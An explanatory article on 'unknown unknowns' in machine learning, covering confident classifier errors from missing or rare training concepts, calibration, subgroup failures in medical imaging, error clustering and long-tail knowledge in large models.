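# Unknown unknowns in machine learning: confident errors from missing or rare concepts, and attempts to find and fix them

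## What an unknown unknown is, and why ordinary testing misses it

In machine learning, an unknown unknown is a prediction that a model makes with high confidence and gets wrong. A known unknown is a wrong prediction made with low confidence, so the low score is a warning. The terms echo a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, at a news briefing in 2002. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) applied them to the errors of predictive models. Unknown unknowns often arise because a concept, such as a class of object or a kind of speech, was absent or rare in the model's training data. They matter because organisations use confidence to decide which predictions a person should check, so nobody checks the confident mistakes.

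### Classifiers and confidence scores

Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might label a web page "hate speech" or "benign", or a photograph "cat" or "dog". Developers train it on examples that are already labeled correctly, then run it on new items. It usually gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1, which should equal the probability that the label is right.

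Almost every deployed classifier has a confidence threshold. The system acts on predictions above it and refers the rest to a person or to whatever procedure was in place before. In an example from Google's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021), a person checks the photos for which a cat detector gives an uncertain answer and never sees the others. This is a sensible use of labour because errors tend to be more common among low-confidence predictions. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) reports a model that answered 85.2% of questions correctly on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. When the least confident 40% of answers were set aside, accuracy on the rest rose to 97.1%. Under such a scheme, the 2.9% of remaining answers that were wrong would go unchecked.

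A classifier's scores can be read as probabilities if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. It is overconfident where its accuracy is lower than its confidence. Calibration is a property of a whole set of predictions, so no single prediction can be well or badly calibrated (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). A perfectly calibrated classifier can still have scores that don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, it could give every prediction the same score, equal to its overall accuracy.

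Calibration on one dataset also may not carry over to another. When the model in the biosecurity audit gave a confidence of 0.9 or more, it was wrong 3.9% of the time on the biology test and 38.1% on questions about the scientific literature, though the second figure is rough because it comes from only 21 answers. Language models can be much further off. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) had them forecast events traded on a prediction market. One model gave 104 answers with at least 90% confidence and got about a third of them right.

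### The formal condition

Write M(x) for the label that a classifier M gives to an input x, y for the true label, c(x) for the confidence and τ for the threshold. Then x is an unknown unknown when

M(x) ≠ y and c(x) > τ.

Bansal and Weld (2018) use this condition in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*. Like Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, they restrict the search to a critical class, the predicted label whose false positives have serious consequences. They also assume an oracle, usually a paid person, who supplies the true label on request, and a budget that limits the number of requests. Attenberg and colleagues had instead treated severity as a matter of degree, without a cutoff, so an error counted for more the more confident the model was.

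The weak point of the formal definition is its threshold, τ. With two classes, the predicted label always has a score of at least 0.5, so the threshold of 0.65 used in several studies is not very high. Maurer and Bennette, in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that even a perfectly calibrated classifier produces "unknown unknowns" under this definition. Of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.65, about 35 should be wrong, and finding them shows only that the scores were accurate. Maurer and Bennette would therefore search for *overconfident* unknown unknowns, places where errors occur more often than the scores imply. Their objection is strongest when the threshold is low. At a confidence of 0.99, a calibrated classifier errs once in a hundred times, so a run of errors there is good evidence of a defect, particularly if the inputs are similar.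 Researchers call a region of similar inputs with many confident errors a blind spot.

The same condition has other names in current work. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) defines a "high-confidence error rate" for legal chatbots as the share of all cases in which the chatbot answers wrongly and rates its own confidence at 9 or more out of 10. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity AI and 31.7% for Meta AI. These percentages are not comparable with those of the biosecurity audit, which divides confident errors by the number of confident answers rather than by all cases.

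### What random testing costs

The obvious way to test a classifier is to have people check a random sample of its outputs. Attenberg and colleagues worked out what this would cost for a filter that keeps advertisements away from pages with hate speech. They assumed that 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech, though they thought the true share was far lower, and that the filter labels 95% of the pages in each class correctly. They mistakenly wrote "95% error rate", but their figures only work out with 95% accuracy.

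The probability that a randomly drawn page is a missed hate page is then 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. A typical sample of 20,000 pages breaks down as follows.

| | Flagged as hate speech | Passed as benign |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hate pages | 19 | 1 |
| 19,980 benign pages | 999 | 18,981 |

Inspectors must therefore read about 20,000 pages on average to find one miss, and they come across about 1,000 false alarms on the way. A sample of 20,000 pages has roughly a 63% chance of containing at least one missed hate page, and inspectors would need about 60,000 pages for a 95% chance. These figures count every miss, whatever the model's confidence. If one miss in ten were confident, finding a single unknown unknown would take about 200,000 inspections on average. Attenberg and colleagues thought that finding one error in a capable production model might take millions of samples from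 its confident predictions.

Errors this rare still matter. A filter with these error rates that processed a billion pages would let 50,000 hate pages through, and even one of them appearing beside a well-known brand could do damage.

The usual summary scores do not reveal the problem either. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 95% here, but a filter that labeled every page benign would score 99.9% and catch no hate speech. For rare classes, people therefore also report precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are hate speech, here 19 out of 1,018, or 1.9%. Recall is the share of hate speech pages that the filter flags, here 19 out of 20, or 95%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. Here it is 3.7%.

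All of these scores ignore confidence. A missed page lowers recall by the same amount whether the filter passed it with confidence 0.51 or 0.99. Recall also takes more work to measure than precision. Inspectors can estimate precision by checking only the flagged pages, but to estimate recall they have to find out how many hate pages the filter passed, which again requires the 20,000 inspections.

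### Why active learning looks in the wrong place

Uniform sampling wastes effort, so a common quality-control procedure is to divide the outputs into bands by confidence and check the same number from each band. This finds more errors than a uniform sample because it over-represents low-confidence cases, but for the same reason, most of the errors it finds are known unknowns.

Active learning, a family of methods for choosing which unlabelled items people should label next to improve the model most, goes further in that direction. Uncertainty sampling picks the items with the lowest confidence. Other methods pick items close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's label flips from one class to the other, or train several models and pick the items on which they disagree. Attenberg and colleagues observe that all these strategies essentially choose the cases where the model is least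 certain. This is a good way to refine a boundary, and near misses have long been useful for teaching both machines and people. But it is a bad way to find confident errors, because the methods skip high-confidence items or give them less weight.

The abstract of *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs, states that "uncertain is not unknown". Han, Dong and Demartini give an example in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021). A classifier trained only on zebras, birds and trains labelled a photograph of an airplane "bird", with a confidence of 0.999. Uncertainty sampling would put that photograph near the end of the queue for checking, because it starts with the predictions the model is least confident about.

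Large language models have the same problem, even with more elaborate measures of doubt. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) examines questions that depend on the local meaning of a word but leave out its definition. It tests three signals of uncertainty from the model DeepSeek V4 Flash: how much ten sampled answers disagreed, how widely the votes spread over the options, and the model's stated confidence. Each signal was scored on how well it ranked wrong answers above right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three scored about 0.62. For common words given a new meaning, disagreement and spread fell to 0.557 and stated confidence to 0.463, slightly worse than chance. Reviewing only the answers the model was unsure about can therefore miss these errors. Confidence flagged errors well once the definition was supplied, which suggests that the warning signal is weakest when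 the needed concept is missing.

### Errors that never come to light

Using a model sometimes exposes errors that testing missed. If a bank's model passes a fraudulent card payment as genuine, the customer will eventually see the charge and complain, and the bank learns the true label at no extra cost. In targeted marketing, the firm usually finds out whether the customer responded. Attenberg and colleagues call such processes self-revealing. In hate-speech filtering, by contrast, a hate page that the filter passes as benign circulates with the rest, and the firm usually never finds out.

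The direction of the error matters too. *Lev-3B* (2026) describes a compact model that sorts sessions in computer logs into normal and anomalous. On one test, it gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to about 98% of sessions, and only about 2% of those predictions were wrong. But these confident errors consisted of 2,105 anomalies labelled normal and 84 false alarms. Analysts who follow up the alerts will see the 84 false alarms but have no reason to open the 2,105 missed sessions, so the model will look excellent to them. Recalibration helped little. After the developers rescaled all the scores by a single factor, the model still missed roughly 1,900 anomalies with high confidence.

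### Other meanings of the term

Writers on machine learning use "unknown unknown" in different senses. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) defines known unknowns as the uncertain aspects of the world that a system can reason about explicitly, and unknown unknowns as the aspects that its model leaves out. Its example is a classifier for stream insects, trained on 54 taxonomic groups. Real stream samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the classifier mislabels all of them because it assigns every image to one of its 54 groups. Dietterich's research group tried rejecting low-confidence predictions. This rule wrongly rejected more than 20% of the insects from the 54 groups and wrongly accepted more than 20% of the foreign objects when the threshold was set to make the two error rates equal.

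Han and colleagues also require high confidence, but they define unknown unknowns as errors caused by classes that are absent from the training data or poorly represented in it. In physics the term is broader. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026) use it for model misspecification, where no setting of a model's parameters matches the process that produced the data. Their known unknowns are uncertainties that physicists recognise and can characterise, such as the resolution of a detector, and their unknown unknowns are inadequacies that physicists may not know exist. A known unknown can become an unknown unknown. For example, astronomers who estimate the distances of galaxies from their colours know that the method is approximate, so they calibrate it on galaxies with precisely measured distances. If that sample contains too many bright, nearby galaxies,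 the stated uncertainty is wrong.

These definitions classify some real cases differently. A leaf that the insect classifier labels "stonefly" with low confidence is an unknown unknown for Dietterich but a known unknown for Attenberg and colleagues. For the physicists, an inadequacy stops being an unknown unknown once somebody has noticed and characterised it. For Attenberg and colleagues, only the classifier's confidence matters, so an error that engineers have known about for years remains an unknown unknown as long as the classifier makes it with high confidence. Bansal and Weld partly reconcile these definitions by treating unmodelled aspects of the world as one possible cause of confident errors, along with biased training data, a difference between training and test data, and a classifier too simple for its task.

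Defining unknown unknowns by confidence is practical because a true label and a confidence score are enough to tell whether a given prediction is one. From here on, "unknown unknown" therefore always means a wrong prediction made with high confidence. The term does not cover unseen classes, unmodelled aspects of the world or misspecified models, which are possible causes of such errors.

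## How a missing or rare concept becomes a confident error

A gap in the training data explains why a classifier gets certain inputs wrong, but not why its confidence is high, since classifiers sometimes give unfamiliar inputs low scores. Whether the score is high or low depends on how the classifier computes its confidence and on what the data lacks. The data may lack a whole class or one subgroup of a class it otherwise covers well, or it may include a subgroup so rarely that the subgroup barely affects training. A dataset that was complete when developers collected it can also develop gaps later, when the inputs change.

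### An absent class

Most neural classifiers compute a raw score for each class and then convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. If the K classes have scores z₁, …, z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

These probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose the zebra, bird and train classifier from Han and colleagues gives the airplane a score of 6 for bird, 1 for train and 0 for zebra. The exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1. Bird therefore gets 403.4/407.1, or 0.991, and train and zebra share the remaining 0.009. No probability is left for "none of these", so the answer would be wrong whatever the scores were.

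The high confidence comes from the gaps between the scores. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so scores of −4, −9 and −10 would give the same probabilities. A confidence of 0.991 means that "bird" fits much better than "train" or "zebra", which can be true even if "bird" fits badly. An airplane has wings and usually has sky behind it, so it resembles a bird more than a zebra. If all three classes had fitted equally badly, each would have received a probability of one third.

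Classifiers of this kind assume that every input belongs to one of the training classes, which is called the closed-set assumption. Valdenegro-Toro contrasts it with the open-set assumption, under which inputs from other classes can appear in use and the model should ideally label them "unknown". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that rejecting predictions with a low softmax probability helped somewhat but did not deal with "fooling" images, which look nothing like a class but still score highly for it.

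Training does little to prevent high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. It adjusts the probability of each label y given an input x only at the inputs in the training data. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) points out that this probability is unregulated where there are no training examples to penalize high confidence.

A stronger result holds for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These networks divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction, the softmax probability of one class approaches 1, provided that no two classes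 have identical coefficients in a region. Beyond some distance the input stays in a single region, where each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing. If two classes start with equal scores that rise by 2 and by 1 per unit of distance, the leading class has a probability of 0.73 after one unit and 0.993 after five.

This result does not apply directly to photographs. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data, and a photo of an airplane in the sky is not especially far from one of a bird in the sky. Hein and colleagues also analyze a different design, the radial basis function network, whose scores depend on the distance to the training examples. They prove that it gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K when an input is far from all of those examples. Confident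 answers about unfamiliar inputs therefore result from particular designs, not from classification itself.

Vision–language models measure how well an image matches a piece of text, so a user can give them any list of class names, including names that no developer planned for. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) argues that a model may still recognise a class that is missing from the list. It counts a concept as recognised if the similarity between the image and the concept's text prompt exceeds a threshold set for that model. By this test, a model might recognise an airplane but still answer "bird" because that was the closest match on its list. Adding "airplane" to the list would then correct the error without new training examples.

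### An absent subgroup

A classifier can also make confident errors on a class that it was trained on. In an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, a model learns to tell cats from dogs using training data in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Nose shape, whiskers and eye shape are available as features and would help, but colour alone separates the two classes perfectly, so the model may learn to rely only on colour. It would then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

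The model becomes confident because no training example contradicts the colour rule. Suppose it computes the probability of "dog" as 1/(1 + exp(−wx)), where x is 1 for a black animal and −1 for any other, and training sets the weight w. Every animal in the training data gets its correct label with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)). The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. At w = 1 the probability is 0.73 and the penalty 0.31, and at w = 5 they are 0.993 and 0.007. A larger weight always lowers the penalty, so training keeps raising the confidence until something else stops it. A white dog has x = −1, the same as a white cat, so at w = 5 the model calls it a cat with a confidence of 0.993.

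Lakkaraju and colleagues created this situation with 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, keeping only black dogs and non-black cats in the training half. They then sorted the confident "cat" predictions into groups of similar images. The groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs contained many errors, while a group of white cats contained few because the training data included white cats. Bansal and Weld reversed the experiment and removed the black cats. Crowd workers rated how black each animal was from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning no patch of any other colour, counted as black.

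Real datasets can have the same flaw by accident. In 2026, *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* audited a seven-category collection of retinal photographs. All the images of diabetic retinopathy came from a source that stored them 1,024 pixels wide, and all the others came from sources that used 512 pixels. Width alone was enough to tell whether an image belonged to the diabetic retinopathy class in 11,221 of 11,223 cases. Diabetic retinopathy at 512 pixels was the missing concept, like the white dog in the earlier example. A network that receives every image at the same size cannot use the width directly, but it may pick up other traces of the source.

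Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, measured how much confidence falls in five types of image classifier when a subgroup is absent from training. They trained each classifier to predict broad categories, such as "dog" or "fungus", from some of the subtypes in each category, then tested it on subtypes it had not seen. The correct answer was still one of the broad categories, so the classifier could have been right every time. These are the results for ResNet-50, a widely used network, in per cent. ImageNet-25, Living-17 and Nonliving-26 all draw on the ImageNet photo collection, and iNaturalist-25 consists of species photographs.

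| Dataset | Accuracy, seen subtypes | Accuracy, unseen subtypes | Confidence, seen subtypes | Confidence, unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0 | 60.7 | 93.4 | 82.3 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 | 56.8 | 93.4 | 84.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0 | 45.3 | 88.1 | 71.8 |
| iNaturalist-25 | 76.2 | 63.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |

Averages like these do not show how many unknown unknowns there were, but they do set a minimum for the average confidence of the errors. On ImageNet-25, the wrong predictions on unseen subtypes must have had an average confidence of at least about 0.55, even if every correct one had a confidence of 1. That is high for a choice among 25 categories.

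Models do become less confident on some kinds of difficult images. Su and colleagues blurred, darkened and otherwise corrupted images of the seen subtypes until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on the unseen ones. Its confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the corrupted images, but by only 9.9 on the unseen subtypes. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar fungus doesn't look abnormal the way a corrupted image does. Rescaling the scores by a factor tuned on seen subtypes reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the unseen ImageNet-25 subtypes only from 21.7 to 17.8 points.

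Models were most overconfident on new subtypes when a category had few subtypes in the training data, and stayed well calibrated on "dog", which had 117. Su and colleagues tested the effect of variety in a controlled experiment, keeping the number of training images per category fixed while changing how many subtypes they came from. Going from one subtype to four reduced the extra calibration error on unseen subtypes from 31 points to 23.

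These classifiers were fairly small and started from random weights. When the researchers instead started from a network pretrained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, the extra calibration error on ImageNet-25 fell from 19.2 points to 12.8. They did not test large vision–language models, so it is unclear how far this result applies to them.

### A rare subgroup

Now suppose the subgroup is present but makes up only 0.1% of the data, and the classifier gets every member wrong. This lowers its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, say from 99.0% to 98.9%. On a test set of 10,000 examples, that is ten extra errors, about as much as the total number of errors would vary by chance from one test set to another.

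Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes more heavily than accuracy does. If the model gives the true label a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 4.6, roughly 460 times the penalty when that probability is 0.99. But training minimises the average over all examples, so if 0.1% of them have a penalty of 4.6, they add only 0.0046 to that average. A large network can also remove this penalty by memorising those few training examples, which does little to improve its predictions on new ones.

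High average accuracy can hide errors on a group even when that group is not tiny. *Towards Accountable AI* (2018) gives the example of a diagnostic system that is 95% accurate overall but makes most of its errors on an under-represented group of patients, so it is very unreliable for them. At the extreme, such a system could misdiagnose every patient in a group that makes up 5% of the total.

Medicine has supplied much of the evidence because its labels are often broad. "Lung cancer", for instance, covers solid and subsolid tumours, which look different on a scan. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for data that contains unlabelled subgroups, on which a model's performance can differ widely from its average. The study examined a model for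 detecting hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen fracture above a randomly chosen X-ray without one, was 0.994. The model found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones.

Those rates imply that the model missed about 12 fractures, about 7 of them cervical, although only 13% of all the fractures were cervical. The subgroups are small, so one more miss among the 38 subtle fractures would change that subgroup's rate by 2.6 points. Both shortfalls were still statistically significant.

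Their most troubling case concerned pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. A radiologist reviewing the errors of a chest X-ray model noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, and its precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. The drain had apparently become a stand-in for the disease, much as colour had for the dogs. Patients without a drain have not yet been treated, so the model did worst on the patients for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

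How well a model does on a subgroup depends on more than rarity. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also trained a model to separate normal from abnormal X-rays of limbs and joints. Metal hardware, such as screws and plates, appeared in only 11% of the abnormal cases, and degenerative joint disease in 43%, yet the model's AUC was 0.98 for hardware and 0.76 for degenerative disease. Hardware is easy to see, while joint degeneration is subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. The researchers list four conditions that can make a model do badly on a subgroup: rarity, inaccurate labels, subtle visual signs, and misleading correlates such as the drain. Collecting more examples is the obvious remedy for rarity, but it would probably achieve little if the new labels were equally bad.

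These medical results show that good averages can hide large failures on subgroups. None of them includes the models' confidence, so it is unclear how many of those failures were unknown unknowns.

In 2025, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined models that classify small regions of mammograms. Race, age, breast density and visible signs of disease are related to one another, so a gap between two groups may be due to a third factor. After accounting for this, the study found that architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, still made false negatives more likely. Race and breast density showed no significant association with false negatives, though density did affect false positives. Checking only the groups that hospitals record could therefore miss the important one. *Beyond Metadata* (2026)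 makes the same point about medical imaging in general, where failures often concentrate in technical or anatomical subgroups that do not match the available records.

### A change between training and use

The training data may have been adequate for a classifier's original purpose, but the classifier is later used for a different one. Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model to distinguish positive from negative Amazon reviews of electronics, then tested it on book reviews. The model's input was a "bag of words", which records the words that occur in a review but not their order.

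A model trained on electronics reviews can fail on book reviews in two ways. Book reviews contain words that are rare in electronics reviews, such as "plot" and "heroine", and these cause the same trouble as any absent or rare subgroup. Some familiar words also change their implications. "Predictable" may be praise for a battery but a complaint about a novel. In this second case, the input looks normal and the training data contained plenty of examples like it, but the rule learned from them is now wrong. A model such as logistic regression, which Bansal and Weld used on similar reviews, adds up a weight for each word, so several misleading words in one review can push the confidence close to 1.

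The world can also change after a classifier is trained, even if the classifier's purpose stays the same. *Model Rectification via Unknown Unknowns Extraction from Deployment Samples* (Abrahao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) recounts an anecdote from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when physicians tried to identify the bacterium behind an unusual number of pneumonia cases that were in fact caused by a new virus. A classifier trained before 2020 would have had no class for COVID-19, which closely resembled an existing class.

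### Why confident errors cluster

A class or subgroup missing from the data produces a blind spot because its members usually resemble one another, as white dogs do in colour and airplanes do in shape. A classifier that relies on colour will treat all white dogs in much the same way, so if it is confidently wrong about one, it is probably wrong about others.

Most methods of searching for unknown unknowns depend on this clustering, which Lakkaraju and colleagues state as two assumptions. The first is that errors due to biased training data occur in specific parts of the input space, not at random. The second is that the available features can distinguish these errors from correct predictions, even though the biased data kept the model from using them. The cat-and-dog data satisfies the second assumption because its features include nose shape and whiskers. The assumption would fail if a necessary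 feature were missing. No algorithm could then use one error to find the next, so any search would do no better than guessing.

There was some evidence that errors cluster before there were algorithms that relied on it. Attenberg and colleagues asked crowd workers to find web pages that a classifier got wrong, then trained a second model on these pages alone to separate the missed objectionable pages from the false alarms. The second model was fairly accurate on pages held back from its training, which would have been impossible if the errors had been unrelated. However, the workers chose the pages themselves. A worker who found one kind of page that earned a bonus had good reason to submit more like it, so the collection may have been more uniform than the classifier's errors as a whole.

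Lakkaraju and colleagues measured clustering more directly. They divided the confident predictions into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and calculated how unevenly the errors were spread over the groups. If q_i is the share of all the errors that falls in group i, the entropy of the spread is

H = −Σ q_i log₂ q_i.

Entropy is 0 if one group contains every error, 2 bits if the errors are spread evenly over four groups, and 3 bits if they are spread evenly over eight. Across four datasets, the entropy was 32–37% lower than when the researchers randomly assigned the same predictions to groups of the same sizes. This difference is clear but moderate, comparable to having the errors spread evenly over four groups instead of eight.

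Some of this clustering was to be expected from the experiment's design. In three of the four datasets, the researchers had created the gap by removing whole subgroups. The figures also came from decision trees, which tend to produce errors in batches because they give every input on the same branch the same label and confidence. The fourth dataset, the shift from electronics to books, is better evidence because nobody had removed a subgroup from it, and its result was in the same range.

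The chest X-rays are a naturally occurring example. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, to the features that the network computes just before its final scores. Drains appeared in 17% of the X-rays in a group with many errors and 84% of those in a group with few, so the method roughly recovered the pattern that the radiologist had found by eye.

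*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) found uneven errors in more capable models as well. It used the internal representations of language models to predict where their confidence would be too high or too low, and found regions of both kinds that overall calibration measures had missed. These measures can miss such regions because overconfidence in one can offset underconfidence in another. For example, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated overall if it is right 50% of the time on a tenth of the questions and 94.4% of the time on the rest.

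*Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) tested VGGT, a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs, on difficult pairs of images. Its failure rate ranged from 27% on pairs showing buildings or textures to 74% on pairs showing celestial objects. VGGT was confident but wrong on pairs such as an aerial view with a ground-level view, and a photograph with a drawing. However, the failure rates include failures at every level of confidence, and the pairs may be hard for reasons other than their rarity in the training data.

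### Where clustering may fail

A model can have several blind spots that are far apart. Bansal and Weld warn that a search that keeps returning to the area around the first error it found may find many errors and still miss an entire region.

Clusters also depend on the measure of similarity. The k-means method that worked for chest drains failed on the limb X-rays, where hardware was about as common in the high-error group (29%) as in the low-error group (26%). *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such failures. Developers train deep networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the label, including differences in how a machine took the image. If such a difference still causes errors, the network's internal features may retain too little information about it for the errors to cluster.

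Su and colleagues found something similar with absent subgroups. They measured how far each image lay from the centre of the nearest category in the network's internal features, expecting unseen subtypes to be further out. An image of an unseen subtype was further out than an image of a seen one only 45–47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A network trained only on broad categories pulls all the subtypes of a category together, including new ones. With the pretrained network, the figure rose to 75% on ImageNet-25, so the investigator's choice of features can determine whether a blind spot is visible.

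Some confident errors may not belong to any cluster. Han and colleagues argue that unknown unknowns can be scattered thinly across the data, outside any group an algorithm selects, and that a search should therefore consider every confident prediction. Abrahao and colleagues define unknown unknowns as forming separable clusters, and leave isolated errors out of their study as outliers. But an isolated error made with a confidence of 0.99 still passes the confidence threshold, and a search that goes cluster by cluster is likely to miss it.

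## Rare concepts in models trained on web-scale data

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from datasets that a research team built for one task. Current language and image models first learn from text or captioned pictures copied in bulk from the web, a stage called pretraining. These collections contain far more concepts but cover them very unevenly. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, searched collections of 3 million to 400 million pictures for concepts that appear in standard tests. Over two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collection.

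Gathering more web data mostly reproduces the same imbalance, because concepts and facts that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in others. Concept counts in four image collections had correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 with one another, although the collections differed greatly in size and filtering. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern for facts in five text collections, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

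### How researchers count a concept

Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found these mentions with entity linking, in which software matches the names in a text to entries in a reference database. Searching for a word instead can include other things with the same name and leave out mentions that use a different name. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

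The counts are rough. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of ten may therefore include only three or four documents that state the fact. Counting all documents that mention Dante, or all that mention Florence, worked less well, because those counts did not predict accuracy on questions whose two entities appeared together fewer than five times.

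For images, Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. For each concept, they counted the images that both a caption search and an image-tagging model picked out. Counting captions alone would have been misleading, because the caption and the image had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of image-caption pairs, depending on the collection.

### Performance and the logarithm of frequency

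Both studies found that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of frequency. If n is the number of training examples of a concept, then

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ n,

where a and b depend on the model and the test. Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same number of points. BLOOM-176B, a language model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. That is about ten points for each tenfold increase. The relation can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy stops at 100%.

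Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model and picked 100 questions from each frequency band. They then deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of the training text, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had had few, because the original model did badly on them too. This is good evidence that frequency causes the difference in accuracy, at least for well-documented facts.

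The image study covered 24 models that generate pictures from text and 10 CLIP models, a widely used kind of vision–language model. The trend held in two checks. In the first, the researchers removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures, in case models did well on frequent concepts only because the training data contained near-copies of the test pictures. In the second, they tested models trained entirely on synthetic pictures and captions, with a different mix of concepts.

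Udandarao and colleagues then built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on it than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since some rare animals are hard to tell apart from their relatives however many pictures a model has seen.

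Neither study recorded confidence, so the results show where errors are common but not how many are unknown unknowns. There is some reason to expect confident errors, because *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering questions about rare facts, notes that language models tend to confuse such facts with more popular ones. This resembles the mistake of the classifier that labelled an airplane "bird", in that the model gives the nearest answer it has learned well.

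### Larger models and reasoning

In 2022, larger models looked unlikely to fix this. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The estimate was very loose, since their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example of the size needed.

Newer models have done much better than that forecast suggested. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They had no access to the training data, so they used the number of published works on a topic, S, as a stand-in for its frequency. An automatic service checked whether the references were real, and a language model judged their relevance. (One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, but in a comparison with human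 reviewers it never passed an invented reference as real.) For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, this formula explained 60% of the variation in quality, on a scale from 0 to 1:

quality = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

and P is the number of parameters in billions. Making a model ten times larger raises z by 1.48, as much as multiplying the literature on a topic by about 1,600. Size therefore compensates for a good deal of rarity.

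It did not compensate for all of it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. (The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion.)

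These two topics overstate the problem for this model. Across all 24 topics, the correlation between its scores and S was only 0.02, compared with a median of 0.55 for the 38 models. Each topic score is also based on at most ten references, and with 32 works on rural dropout, there were few correct answers to give. The study shows a clear dependence on frequency in most models, but little evidence of it in the strongest one.

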